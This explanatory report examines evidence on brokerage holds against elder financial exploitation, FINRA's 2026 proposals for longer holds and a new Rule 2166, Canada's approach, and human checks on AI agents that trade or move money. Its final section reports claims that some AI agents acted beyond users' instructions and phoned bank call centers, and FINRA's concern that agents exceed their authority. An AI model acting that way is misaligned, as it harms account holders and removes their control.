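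These reports include cases of exploitation by relatives and caregivers, which are mostly missing from fraud-complaint databases. Carlin and colleagues cite a federal sample of 1,051 cases, of which 36% involved a family member and 25% a caregiver. The average loss was $50,200 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger.

### How large the effect was

The main estimate is a reduction of 0.186 reports per county per month, or about two a year. Its standard error is 0.092, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.37 fewer reports, or from almost zero to 28% of the average. Without controls for local income, credit scores and similar characteristics, the estimate is slightly larger but the interval includes zero. The 14% reduction is relative to the average for the whole period. By the end of 2020, the average county had 2.4 reports a month,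 and 0.186 is 8% of that.

The authors ran a separate check using crimes that local police had reported to the FBI. They compared financial crimes in which someone aged 65 or older lost money with those against people aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. The table gives both sets of results, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Months since the law took effect | Change in suspicious activity reports, per county per month | Change in police-recorded crimes, per state per month |
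|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.02 (0.05) | baseline |
| 6–11 | −0.12 (0.09) | −2.0 (2.5) |
| 12–17 | −0.21 (0.11) | −0.8 (3.3) |
| 18–23 | −0.30 (0.13) | −3.7 (2.9) |
| 24–29 | −0.39 (0.15) | −5.2 (2.5) |
| 30–35 | −0.39 (0.17) | −5.8 (3.0) |
| 36–41 | −0.49 (0.19) | −9.9 (5.1) |
| 42–47 | −0.57 (0.25) | −11.5 (3.9) |

Researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. The estimates for suspicious activity reports meet that standard from month 18, while the police estimates first meet it in the third year. The police estimates also use the first six months under the law as their baseline, and using the six months before it would make each fall about 1.5 crimes smaller. The authors advise readers to concentrate on the earlier results because only the first states to adopt the law contribute to the later ones, but the early police estimates could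 easily be due to chance.

Because most monthly counts are zero, the authors also fitted a Poisson model, which is designed for counts. The estimated fall in all reports is about 14% in months 18 to 23, but none of the model's estimates for all reports is significant at the usual 5% level. The result is clearer for reports involving fund transfers, with an estimated fall of about 35% by months 30 to 35. This is encouraging because transfers are what a hold can stop.

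The estimated fall in suspected cases has grown between drafts. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) reported a fall of 4% to 6%, along with a 4.5% drop in personal bankruptcies. In another draft, Carlin and colleagues put the fall in suspected cases at 6% to 9%. Extra years of data could explain the larger estimate if the effect builds up slowly. The abstract of the journal version, *Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2023), no longer includes the bankruptcy result.

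### Where the effect was strongest

Reports fell more in counties with more investment advisers and brokers per head, and the study found no effect in counties with neither. This supports the idea that the professionals contributed to the decline. The effect was also larger where advisers had wealthier clients.

The effect was also larger where older people had fewer social ties, as measured by Facebook friendships and the number of religious congregations. An isolated widow may have nobody except her adviser to notice that her nephew is emptying her account. However, in the 2020 version, Carlin and colleagues attributed the laws' effectiveness partly to "deeper social connections". That is hard to reconcile with the later result, and I would not put much weight on either.

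Brokers seemed to matter less than advisers. When the authors included both in one model, only the number of advisers clearly predicted a larger fall. They suggest this is because advisers know their clients better, while brokers more often handle single transactions. But about 85% of advisers are also registered as brokers, so the data can barely separate the two.

The study doesn't estimate the effect of FINRA's Rule 2165 because the rule took effect everywhere on the same day, leaving no states without it for comparison. It also tested whether state laws had less effect after February 2018, when brokers nationwide gained similar powers, and found no significant difference. But the margin of error is so wide that the state laws' effect could have disappeared after that date or more than doubled.

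### Do fewer reports mean less exploitation?

If the compliance officer in the widower's case stops the nephew's $60,000 wire, her firm must still file a suspicious activity report, because the duty covers attempted transactions. The hold saves the widower's money, but the study's count is the same as if the firm had sent the money and reported the theft.

The fall in reports must therefore come mainly from something else. Carlin and colleagues suggest that relatives hear about the new safeguards when a customer names a trusted contact, and decide not to exploit the customer. Firms may also step in before the amount reaches $5,000. The researchers note that their method misses larger attempts that a firm interrupts, so it may understate the benefit of the laws. This omission also makes the estimate poor evidence about the effect of holds.

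Changes in reporting could also lower the number of reports. Better detection would increase reports, as the authors say, so it can't explain the fall. It is harder to rule out that firms are clearing up false alarms before they report them. If the widower's daughter confirms that he really owes his nephew $60,000, the firm may have nothing left to report, and the count falls even though no theft was prevented.

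The authors answer this with the police figures, which include only crimes with an actual loss. Those crimes also fell, and the fall was larger among crimes with losses above the median. But the median loss was only about $700, so many of these crimes had little to do with a brokerage account. The authors also note that FinCEN's reporting requirements didn't change when states adopted their laws, and that reports about insider trading and terrorist financing didn't fall in a similar way.

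Two of the study's authors are from Rice University, whose business school published a summary, *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*. It reports significant falls in cases involving debit cards, credit cards and personal checks as well as wires. This raises another doubt, because a broker can't place a hold on a credit card purchase. The 2022 manuscript even used credit card cases as a control because advisers and brokers seldom handle them. Banks and other depository institutions filed about 72% of the reports, and separate securities firms only 1.5%. The laws may have made bank staff more alert in general, or thieves more cautious. Something unrelated to the laws may also have reduced reports in the adopting states.

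Even if the laws caused the whole fall, holds may have contributed little to it. The model act combines holds with calls to a designated contact, legal immunity and mandatory reports to APS, and the main estimate treats all adopting states alike, so it doesn't isolate the effect of holds. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that firms there handle nine out of ten cases by calling a trusted contact and use a hold as a last resort.

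Carlin and colleagues conclude that "permissive" laws can work without penalties or rewards. The study's own comparison of the rules lists reporting to APS as mandatory under the model act, so Rice Business is wrong to say that the act allows professionals to report suspicious activity without requiring it. A visit from APS after a mandatory report might have protected some customers better than any hold. One way to find out would be to compare states that require reports with states like South Carolina, where reporting is optional.

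### Where thieves might go instead

A thief who can't get money out of a brokerage account may try to get it elsewhere. The nephew could ask his uncle to write checks from his bank account, and a scammer could tell a customer to buy gift cards.

Carlin and colleagues found that in months 42 to 47, reports from depository institutions were down by 0.81 per county per month, while reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, were up by 0.08. They take the lack of a fall at money services businesses as a sign that the laws worked where advisers and brokers were present, but the same pattern would appear if a few thieves had moved to money services businesses. The rise was only about a tenth of the fall and barely significant, so thieves probably didn't move there in large numbers. But gift cards, cash and payments under $5,000 might never appear in the reports.

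Displacement could also distort the comparison. A scammer abroad who finds older customers in Alabama harder to rob can call people in New York instead, which would raise the number of reports in a state without a law. The scammer can also call 60-year-olds in Alabama, which would raise the number of crimes against the younger comparison group. Either change would make the law look more effective than it was.

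### Why a pause might work

A hold gives a deceived customer time to change her mind, though some people do so without help. *Exposed to Scams*, by DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, describes targets who start dealing with a scammer, then recognize the deception and stop. SCARS's *Exposed To Scams*, which republishes the research, gives results for 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam. Of these, 47% never engaged with the scammer, 30% engaged but lost nothing, and 23% lost money, so more than half of those who engaged avoided a loss.

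That proportion is probably too optimistic for a firm deciding whether to place a hold. People who report a scam have already realized that it is one. A customer who still believes in her online fiancé won't file a complaint, and she is also the kind of customer a hold is least likely to persuade.

The same problem affects the survey in *Correlates of responding to and becoming victimized by fraud* (DeLiema, Li and Mottola, 2023), which linked prior knowledge of fraud to fewer losses. It covered scams that offered opportunities, scams that made threats, fake purchases and phishing. People who read about fraud may be more careful anyway, so the survey can't show that the knowledge protected them, let alone that a hold would.

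A pause should work best against scams that depend on haste. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, lists urgency and scarcity among fraudsters' usual methods, along with promises of high returns, claims of official authority and social pressure. If a scammer has told a customer to send money by five o'clock, a hold stops her from meeting the deadline. But if she believes he works for the FBI, the hold doesn't change that, and he can call her every day until it ends.

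Strong emotions may also fade during a pause, though the evidence is thin. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* describes contact with a scammer as potentially very emotional, and calls for research into how emotion affects older people's decisions. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, an experiment on emotional pleas, older adults were more inclined than younger ones to believe the pleas, and this belief was associated with larger donations to murderers who were lying. But age had no direct effect on giving, and both groups gave these liars about $31. The experiment measured belief and small gifts, so it doesn't show whether someone about to wire her savings would change her mind after three weeks.

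A hold won't change the mind of a nephew who is using a power of attorney to exploit a relative, because he isn't acting out of confusion or panic. It helps only if someone else uses the time to check his story or take away his authority.

Holds can stop money from leaving, as they did in the four cases in FINRA's 2021 filing. But a firm is more likely to tell regulators about a success than a failure, and it may never learn that a customer later sent the money from her bank. A customer as deceived as Judith Boivin, who testified for Maryland's bank law, could wait out a five-week hold or use her other accounts.

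### What a direct test would need

The age cutoff in Rule 2165 offers one way to test whether holds reduce losses. A healthy customer becomes a specified adult on her 65th birthday, so a firm can use the rule to hold her wire that day but not the day before. If holds reduce losses, customers just over 65 should lose less than the trend among slightly younger customers would predict, and that gap should have appeared only after the rule took effect in February 2018.

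Researchers would need data from several large firms on losses by customers' exact age. They would also have to adjust for retirement, because many people move their savings at about 65, and for state laws and account agreements that already let firms delay payments for younger customers.

A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. A firm could randomize doubtful cases, in which its own reviewers disagree about whether they have enough evidence for a hold, but it should not send a wire it firmly believes is a theft just to create a control group. The firm would call and warn every customer in the trial, then ask the reviewers to reconsider. If they still disagreed, it would hold a random half of the transactions, provided the officer in charge reasonably believed exploitation was involved, and carry out the other half.

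The main outcome should be the total each customer loses to exploitation across all her accounts over the following year. Measuring only the held wire would count a customer as protected even if she sent the same money from her bank a week later. The researchers would need her permission to see records from other institutions, and an independent reviewer to decide which payments resulted from exploitation. They would also have to record account transfers and any harm caused by delaying legitimate payments.

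The number of customers the trial needs depends on how well holds work. Suppose half the customers in the control group lose money within a year. If holds cut that to 35%, a trial with about 170 customers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If holds cut it only to 45%, each group would need nearly 1,600 customers for the same chance, and several large firms would probably have to pool their cases.

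## How long should a hold last, whom should it cover, and what if the firm is wrong?

Without waiting for a trial of that kind, FINRA asked the SEC on August 13, 2026, to approve longer holds and to let firms delay payments by customers of any age. The filing, SR-FINRA-2026-018, would raise the maximum hold under Rule 2165 from 55 business days to 145. It would also create Rule 2166, which would allow delays of up to 10 business days. A firm using either rule can mistakenly stop a customer who has a good reason for her request, or release the savings of a customer who is being robbed. Much of the dispute over the filing is about how many mistaken holds to accept to prevent more thefts.

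### What the August filing would change

The filing adds three periods of 30 business days after day 55. They would end on days 85, 115 and 145, the last about 29 weeks after the hold begins.

Under FINRA's January notice, a firm may use each extra period only if it has made reasonable efforts to ask the authority about the case, has not received a response, and still reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer. InvestmentNews reports the same conditions in the August filing. If the authority asks for more time, the firm may continue the hold outside this timetable.

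When a hold first passes day 55, the firm must also notify the trusted contact and everyone authorized to act on the account, with exceptions. Under the January version, the firm must give the reason for the extension, how long it could last and a way to ask questions. It does not have to send further notice on day 85 or day 115.

In the widower's case, the compliance officer had to decide on day 55 whether to send $60,000 to the nephew she believed was stealing it. Under the proposal, if APS had ignored her calls, she could have documented them, notified the widower and his daughter, and kept the hold until day 85. If APS had told her that it had closed the case, she could not have used the extension.

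The January notice also proposed that a report to a federal authority count toward a longer hold, since many thieves operate across state lines. The proposal would also let staff in specialized senior-protection or fraud-prevention roles place holds, which FINRA refused to allow when it wrote the original rule.

Rule 2166 is simpler because it doesn't depend on age or impairment. It would cover a healthy 50-year-old in a romance scam, whom Rule 2165 leaves out. A firm may delay any adult customer's transaction or disbursement if it reasonably believes that someone has defrauded or tried to defraud the customer, is doing so now, or will do so. FINRA's summary of the filing says such fraud includes identity theft and account takeovers. The January draft requires notice within two business days and a record of whatever the firm told the customer about the suspected fraud. A regulator, an agency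 or a court could end the delay early or extend it.

FINRA wants firms to use the delay to talk to the customer away from the scammer and persuade her not to go ahead with the transaction. In January it proposed a hold of five business days. Firms and advocacy groups asked for longer, according to InvestmentNews, and FINRA argues in its filing that ten days would make it easier to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps arrange a meeting in person. It concedes that the customer's money would be tied up for longer. The meeting is probably the best reason for the longer hold, because a scammer can listen to a telephone call and coach the customer through it but can't easily do that in a branch office. Five days leave little time to arrange a visit.

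### When the SEC must decide

The SEC had not announced a decision by late November 2026. FINRA's regulatory agenda listed the filing as pending on October 12, and none of the ten releases dated October 15 to November 23 in the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* is about the filing.

The SEC generally has up to 240 days to rule on a filing after publishing it in the Federal Register. Comments on this filing were due September 30, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026). If the SEC allowed its usual 21 days for comments, it published the filing around September 9, and the 240 days will end in early May 2027.

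That deadline can be extended. When FINRA last asked for longer holds, according to the Federal Register, the SEC opened formal proceedings in September 2021, and in December FINRA agreed to extend the SEC's deadline to February 23, 2022. The SEC approved the change in January 2022.

### Waiting for an agency that doesn't answer

The argument for allowing holds of up to 145 business days is that government agencies work slowly. Firms complained to FINRA that some agencies had not answered requests for an update. NAPSA, the association of APS programs, says some investigations last more than a year, or about 250 business days, so even the proposed maximum would be too short for the slowest cases.

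The American Securities Association (ASA), a trade group for regional financial firms, supports short delays but not long ones. Its president, Chris Iacovella, said the rules should not force investors "who have done everything right to endure months-long freezes". The group also asked FINRA to limit data collection and to keep temporary holds from effectively becoming freezes, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*. FINRA kept the 145 days. It argues that the conditions confine long holds to cases that need them, and that a firm must hold only particular instructions and let legitimate payments through.

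That answers part of the objection. A customer whose firm holds one wire can still pay her rent. But if the firm holds her request to move her whole account to another firm, all her investments stay where they are for seven months.

The condition that the agency has not responded is harder to defend. The agency might be silent because an investigator has a backlog and will reach the case next month, or because nobody will ever open the file. The proposal treats the two alike, so a customer whose file is never opened may wait longest.

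The value of extra time depends on how likely someone is to act during it. Suppose the officer thinks there is an 80% chance that the nephew is stealing the $60,000. If he isn't, holding the money for another 30 days will cost the family $3,000 in interest and trouble. The expected cost of waiting is 20% of $3,000, or $600. The expected benefit is 80% of $60,000, or $48,000, multiplied by the chance that someone takes away the nephew's authority in those 30 days. Waiting is worthwhile if that chance is above 1.25%. If the officer is only 50% sure and a mistake would cost $10,000, the chance has to be above about 17%.

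A long hold makes sense when the evidence is strong, even if the agency is slow, but it is hard to justify on a weak suspicion. FINRA requires the firm to still have a reasonable belief, which is the same standard it had to meet on the first day. A stricter standard after day 55 would better fit the harms involved. It would also help to know how often agencies that haven't answered by day 55 act by day 145, but FINRA's 2020 survey of firms doesn't show this.

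If a report to a federal authority such as the FBI counts, a firm might meet the "no response" condition in nearly every case. Reporting to the FBI makes sense when the scammer is abroad, but the FBI's complaint center receives so many complaints that few firms could expect a personal reply.

Long holds also raise the suspicion that a firm is acting for its own benefit. In an earlier letter about the amendments that became the 55-day limit, PIABA warned that a firm might delay a customer in bad faith to earn another month of commissions or fees. A firm that charges 1% a year on a $500,000 account would earn only about $1,700 during the extra 90 business days, which hardly justifies the risk of a lawsuit. It has more to gain by using the time to talk the customer out of leaving. PIABA proposed requiring firms to report each case of suspected exploitation to APS and the state securities regulator,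 as the NASAA model act does.

### Notice, oversight and holds by contract

SIFMA (2026) supports Rule 2166 but objects to requiring firms to notify the trusted contact and everyone with authority over the account. FINRA's exceptions for people who are unavailable or under suspicion don't help a customer who recognizes the scam when the firm calls and would rather keep it to herself. FINRA could protect her privacy by dropping the duty to notify others if the customer cancels the request before the two days are up. A firm that couldn't persuade her to cancel would still have to notify them.

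NASAA (2026) supports the proposals but wants clear oversight requirements for holds, guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief, and timely, sufficiently detailed notices. FINRA's January draft relies instead on written procedures, training and records, which its examiners can inspect later. An examiner can catch a firm that places careless holds, but usually months after the customer has her money back. NASAA's request for guidance seems right, particularly for Rule 2166. Firms had a few years of experience with Rule 2165 before anyone asked for holds of more than 55 days. The new rule would extend the same undefined standard of reasonable belief to every adult customer at once.

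These safeguards apply only to firms that want the safe harbor. FINRA acknowledges that holds under firms' account agreements sometimes last longer than five business days. The proposal would not restrict such agreements, and SIFMA wants the rule to state that firms may keep using them. A customer who reads that the limit is ten days might therefore find that her contract allows a longer hold. FINRA's general conduct rules would still apply, but not the ten-day limit or the duty to notify her within two days. To make ten days a real maximum, the SEC would have to limit what firms can put in their contracts.

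Transfers between firms raise a further difficulty because the firm that knows the customer may not be the one that receives the transfer request. Apex Clearing (2026), which holds assets for many introducing firms and investment advisers, supports Rule 2166 but asks how it would fit with the rules on account transfers. Thieves also exploit transfers, and FINRA held a roundtable on this kind of fraud in February 2026. It planned to ask for comments on possible measures by the end of the year.

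### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a 42-year-old asks her brokerage firm to wire $90,000 to a title company for a house she is buying on Friday. Her broker notices that the bank details differ from those she sent last week. A thief who broke into her email might have changed them, or the title company might have changed banks. If a thief gets the money, it may be abroad by the afternoon, and money sent overseas is often gone for good (PIABA, 2026). If the firm holds a genuine payment for ten business days, she may lose the house and her deposit.

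The two cases look the same to the broker, but he can tell them apart by calling the title company at a number from an independent source. An hour's delay would probably be enough. The maximum length of a hold matters less here than whether the firm calls at once. January's notice doesn't mention a duty to lift a delay as soon as such a call shows that the payment is legitimate, though by then the firm would no longer reasonably believe there was fraud.

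A mistaken hold on a sale has a different cost. If a customer tries to sell $200,000 of shares and the price falls 12% during the hold, she loses $24,000. If the price rises 12%, she gains as much and is unlikely to complain. A firm that held 100 legitimate sales might therefore cost its customers nothing on average and still face dozens of claims. Cadwalader's *FINRA Amends Rule Protecting Seniors From Financial Exploitation* (2022) raises the question of whether a firm is liable for stopping a trade that would have been profitable, but does not answer it. PIABA had warned of the same danger in its earlier letter.

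Other harms are hard to measure in dollars. A 70-year-old who wants to help a partner her children dislike may have to explain the relationship to a compliance officer. Her daughter, as the trusted contact, may learn about a payment her mother meant to keep private. Releasing the money later doesn't undo either harm. FINRA lists lost investment opportunities, missed deadlines, damaged relationships and reduced customer autonomy among the drawbacks of its proposals. It expects these to grow with the length of the hold but says it can't estimate their size.

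Even so, a missed theft is often worse. Suppose a hold on the 80-year-old's $300,000 wire has an even chance of saving the money if someone is robbing her, and would cost her $10,000 if nobody is. The hold is worth placing when the chance of theft is above about 6%, the point at which the expected saving equals the expected cost. If a mistaken hold would cost her $60,000, perhaps because a house purchase falls through, the chance must be above about 29%. Both numbers are below 50%, so a firm can be right to place a hold even when it thinks the request is probably genuine. A good policy will therefore produce many mistaken holds, and their number alone doesn't show that firms are careless.

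The calculation also shows that a firm needs better evidence when the delay itself could be ruinous, which makes a single meaning of "reasonable belief" awkward. NASAA's guidance could require firms to ask about deadlines and penalties before placing a hold, and to record the answers.

### Should a firm have to act?

PIABA's main objection to the 2026 proposals is that holds remain optional, even when a firm believes a scammer is about to take a customer's savings. It would like a mandatory rule.

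FINRA kept the rule optional in August. In January it acknowledged that firms that chose not to delay a payment might face complaints and lawsuits, but it said this risk exists with or without the new rule. It also argued that a safe harbor strikes the right balance between protecting investors and sparing firms that act in good faith from liability. SIFMA agrees and describes Rule 2166 as one more tool that firms may use.

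Even with a safe harbor, a firm has an incentive not to place a hold, because a hold takes staff time and may lose the firm a client, while the customer bears most of the loss from a theft. A duty would counter that incentive. If the firm were liable whenever it failed to stop a theft it reasonably suspected, it would have a reason to investigate.

But a duty to place holds could be dangerous when the standard is so vague. After every theft, the customer's lawyer could find some sign that the broker had missed. Firms would protect themselves by holding anything unusual, and since a safe harbor would cover most of those holds, the firms' caution would mainly hurt customers whose legitimate requests were delayed. PIABA itself worried about such customers in its earlier letter.

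A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could require a broker who suspects fraud to tell a supervisor, the firm to try to reach the customer before sending the money, and the officer to record why she did or didn't place a hold. A firm would then break the rule by ignoring a suspicion, but not by making an honest mistake after looking into it. This would also help address PIABA's complaint that firms collect trusted contacts and don't call them.

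Firms can do more about missed thefts without being given a new duty. FINRA's notice confirms that privacy law generally lets a firm share information with another financial institution to prevent fraud. A brokerage firm that stops a suspicious wire could therefore warn the customer's bank in case the scammer sends her there next.

### What a customer can do about a mistaken hold

She can first object to the firm and show why the request is genuine. If that fails, she can ask the state securities regulator, APS or a court to end the hold. She can also complain to FINRA, though Rule 2165 doesn't list FINRA among the bodies that can end a hold.

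Neither rule creates a quick appeal to someone independent. Outside remedies are therefore nearly useless against a ten-day delay, because few regulators or courts would settle the matter before the delay ended. They are more realistic for a 145-day hold, but the agency the customer asks to release her money may be the one that has not answered the firm. Moving her account doesn't solve the problem either, since the firm can hold the transfer if it believes someone is using it to exploit her.

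Afterward she can seek compensation. Most brokerage agreements require arbitration of disputes, and FINRA runs the main forum. She could argue that the firm broke its contract or was careless, for example by ignoring a letter from her title company. The safe harbor isn't a complete defense, but an arbitration panel may well treat compliance with Rule 2165 as a sign that the firm acted reasonably. A state immunity law, where one applies, would make her claim even harder to win.

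A customer whose firm sent her money to a thief had no right to a hold, so she needs another basis for a claim, such as a contract, a state law, or evidence that the broker ignored warnings a careful professional would have acted on. If she gave the order herself and repeated it after the firm questioned her, the firm has a strong defense.

Arbitration is also a poor way to settle what the rules mean. FINRA's arbitrators have to explain an award only if all the parties ask, and one panel's decision doesn't bind the next. If a panel awarded $24,000 without explanation to a customer whose sale was delayed, a compliance officer couldn't tell whether the firm had lacked a reasonable belief that she was being exploited, forgotten to send the notice, or held the order too long after she had proved her case.

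A faster internal remedy would be useful. A rule could require the firm to give a customer who objects a second decision within two business days, made by an officer who had no part in the first. This would cost little compared with a lawsuit and would catch the cases in which the firm had failed to read what the customer sent.

### Age 65 and the right to make a mistake

Once a firm suspects exploitation, the customer's age determines how long it can hold the money:

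| Healthy customer | Longest pause under FINRA's rules now | Longest pause as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 64 | None | 10 business days |
| Aged 65 | 55 business days | 145 business days |

The filing therefore gives younger customers some protection but widens the difference at 65. If two sisters, aged 64 and 65, fell for the same investment scam on the same day, the firm would have to decide about the younger sister's wire within two weeks but could hold the older sister's for seven months.

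An age limit is practical because a firm knows its customers' dates of birth and doesn't have to judge their mental capacity before it acts. FINRA cites the severity of older customers' losses and the existence of agencies such as APS as reasons for longer holds under Rule 2165. It says the same considerations and resources don't necessarily exist for younger victims.

The argument about agencies is weaker than it looks because in many states Adult Protective Services (APS) serves only adults who are impaired or otherwise vulnerable, and a competent adult can usually refuse its help. A healthy 66-year-old in a romance scam may meet FINRA's age test but not qualify for APS, in which case waiting 145 days for the agency to act would be pointless.

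In *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, Yon (2026), an individual investor, supports efforts to prevent fraud but fears that firms could use Rule 2166 for "unjustified interference" under the guise of protection. FINRA accepts that some customers will think a delay harms their autonomy more than it helps their finances, and that some may leave their firms because of it. It responds by keeping the delay short and requiring reasonable belief, notice and records.

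The strength of the objection depends on how the instruction came about. If a thief took over the customer's account, she never gave the instruction, and stopping the transaction respects her wishes. If a caregiver threatened her, a pause gives her a chance to say what she wants. A customer who believes that her online fiancé needs surgery has made her choice on false information, and she can choose better once the firm has shown her that his photographs are of someone else.

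The hardest case is a competent customer who has seen the evidence and still wants to send the money. She could send it after ten business days if she were 64, but at 65 she might have to wait until the end of July for a payment she ordered in January. She may be persisting because of the scam, as Judith Boivin did when she believed for three months that she was helping the FBI. But a younger victim can be just as deceived, so this doesn't justify changing the rule when a customer turns 65.

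A more consistent rule would use age as a criterion only for the first few weeks, while the firm is still finding out what is happening. To extend a hold beyond day 55, the firm could be required to show some sign of impairment or coercion, or a request from an authority. The widower's hold would continue, because his nephew controls the account and the widower may not be able to protect himself. The healthy 66-year-old would get a long warning, and then the firm would release her money.

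### Canada's rule has no fixed maximum

Canada's securities regulators, by contrast, set no maximum length for a hold. Their rule is section 13.19 of National Instrument 31-103, which covers the conduct of registered firms. The section took effect on December 31, 2021. It requires the firm to tell the client about the hold and the reasons for it as soon as possible, and to review the facts as soon as possible and reasonably often after that. Within the first 30 days, and within each 30-day period after that, the firm must either lift the hold or tell the client that it has decided to continue the hold and why.

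A Canadian firm would have to give its client reasons at least seven times during a 29-week hold, the maximum FINRA has proposed. FINRA's January draft would require a firm to notify the customer twice, at the start and when the hold passed day 55.

The Canadian rule also covers a different group, "vulnerable clients", meaning those who might have an illness, impairment, disability or limitation from aging that puts them at risk of exploitation. A healthy 66-year-old wouldn't qualify on age alone. Unlike FINRA's rule, the Canadian rule also lets a firm place a hold when the firm reasonably believes that a client lacks the mental capacity to make financial decisions, even if nobody is exploiting the client. The firm could therefore stop the man with early dementia from putting all his savings into one speculative stock, provided his condition had progressed that far.

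Under Canada's approach, a stubborn firm could hold a client's money indefinitely by sending the same explanation every month, and the client would have to find a regulator or court willing to intervene. A fixed maximum prevents that, but a firm then loses its protection on a set date even if the evidence of theft has grown stronger. Section 13.19 limits when firms may place holds but doesn't give them immunity from clients' claims, so a Canadian firm has more reason to be careful about continuing one.

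FINRA could combine the two approaches by keeping the 145-day limit and also requiring a fresh decision, with reasons, on days 85 and 115. The firm already has to contact the authority and reconsider its belief before each extension, so telling the customer what it concluded would add little work. The customer would then know which facts she had to disprove, and an officer who couldn't write down a current reason for the hold would have to question it.

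## What human checks now apply when an AI agent moves money?

FINRA and the SEC appear to have no rule that specifically requires a person to approve what a customer's AI agent does with her money. As of late 2026, most checks are settings that brokerage firms and payment companies offer, and the customer can often switch them off. Several large banks don't let outside agents move money at all.

### What regulators have told firms

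FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents on December 9, 2025, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists seven risks, two of which concern human control. An agent may act "without human validation and approval" or go beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority".

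Acting without approval and exceeding authority are separate problems. If an agent told to buy $200 of Ford stock does so without checking again, it has acted without approval but within its authority. If it buys $2,000 of the stock, it has exceeded its authority. A limit written as an instruction works only if the agent understands and follows it.

FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. It doesn't specify an amount of money or a type of action that requires a person's approval. Its existing rules still apply, including Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. This advice is for firms that are exploring and developing agents themselves, so it offers little guidance about an agent that a customer connects to her own account.

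FINRA returned to the subject on January 27, 2026 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert described six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore, including some that execute trades and some that look for fraud. He warned that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision is designed for. He also said that his post created no new requirements. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, similarly said in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI".

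The SEC has said its examiners will look at how firms use AI in their core operations. Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) notes that the agency now calls AI "super intelligence". Exam priorities show firms what examiners will ask about, but they don't change the rules.

Some members of Congress doubt that the existing rules are enough. On June 23, 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about brokerage firms that let agents trade, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and requested an answer by July 31. *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes their concern about "the accountability of AI developers". The concern is reasonable because FINRA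 can discipline a brokerage firm but has no obvious authority over a company that only supplies the model.

### Where agents can trade, and where they can't

The largest experiment is at Robinhood, an app-based brokerage firm with about 29 million customers. In May 2026 it let customers connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI agents to other software. At the end of September it began giving all its customers access to built-in agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents.

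Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day for each of those accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and balances as well as trades.

Other firms have chosen different limits. Finder reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers cap the size of each trade and the total an agent can spend. Public, another brokerage firm, requires the customer to approve an agent before it starts. SoFi's Composer follows rules that the customer sets and can test against past prices. The customer's decision at Public or SoFi may therefore cover a whole strategy rather than each trade.

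Several banks have moved in the opposite direction. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes announcements by four institutions in October 2026:

| Institution | Can an outside agent move money? | What the institution permits or says |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | Read-only access through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | No | Is developing connections that only supply information |
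| Citigroup | No | Limited read-only access through approved services |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk | Treats every payment by the agent as authorized by the customer |

Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on November 24, disclaim any duty to monitor agents and let the bank cut off an agent's access at any time. JPMorgan forbids outside agents, but its new terms, effective January 1, 2027, will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own if the customer has given it access, which puts the risk on the customer.

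Banks have reason to worry about security, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks just like the customer to the bank's systems, as National Law Review points out. Schwab says it blocks major agents 10 to 20 times a week, so it can detect some of them, but the figure doesn't include those that get through. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* relays an Axios report that some agents had appeared to act beyond their users' instructions and some had phoned bank call centers. Those claims rest on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its own platforms.

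Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, is also worried about liability. According to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, he said neither Schwab nor its clients can control an outside agent, and asked who would have to pay if it made a mistake.

But banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could automatically move a household's cash from a checking account paying about 0.1% to an alternative paying 3.3% to 5%, which a customer might want. National Law Review cites one estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. A total ban on agents therefore protects the bank's cheap deposits as well as the customer's savings.

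### One trade at Robinhood

Suppose a customer deposits $5,000 in a Robinhood account for her AI agent and tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls 2% in a day. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that an outside agent can read the details of all her Robinhood accounts, including positions and past orders, but can trade only in the one she opened for it.

When the price falls, the agent can use one tool to simulate the order and see any warnings, and another to place it. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools for an early version of the service, none of which withdrew cash or sent it to another person. The agent could therefore make transactions but not disbursements, as brokerage rules use the terms. This is a strong protection against theft, though the agent can still lose her money by trading badly.

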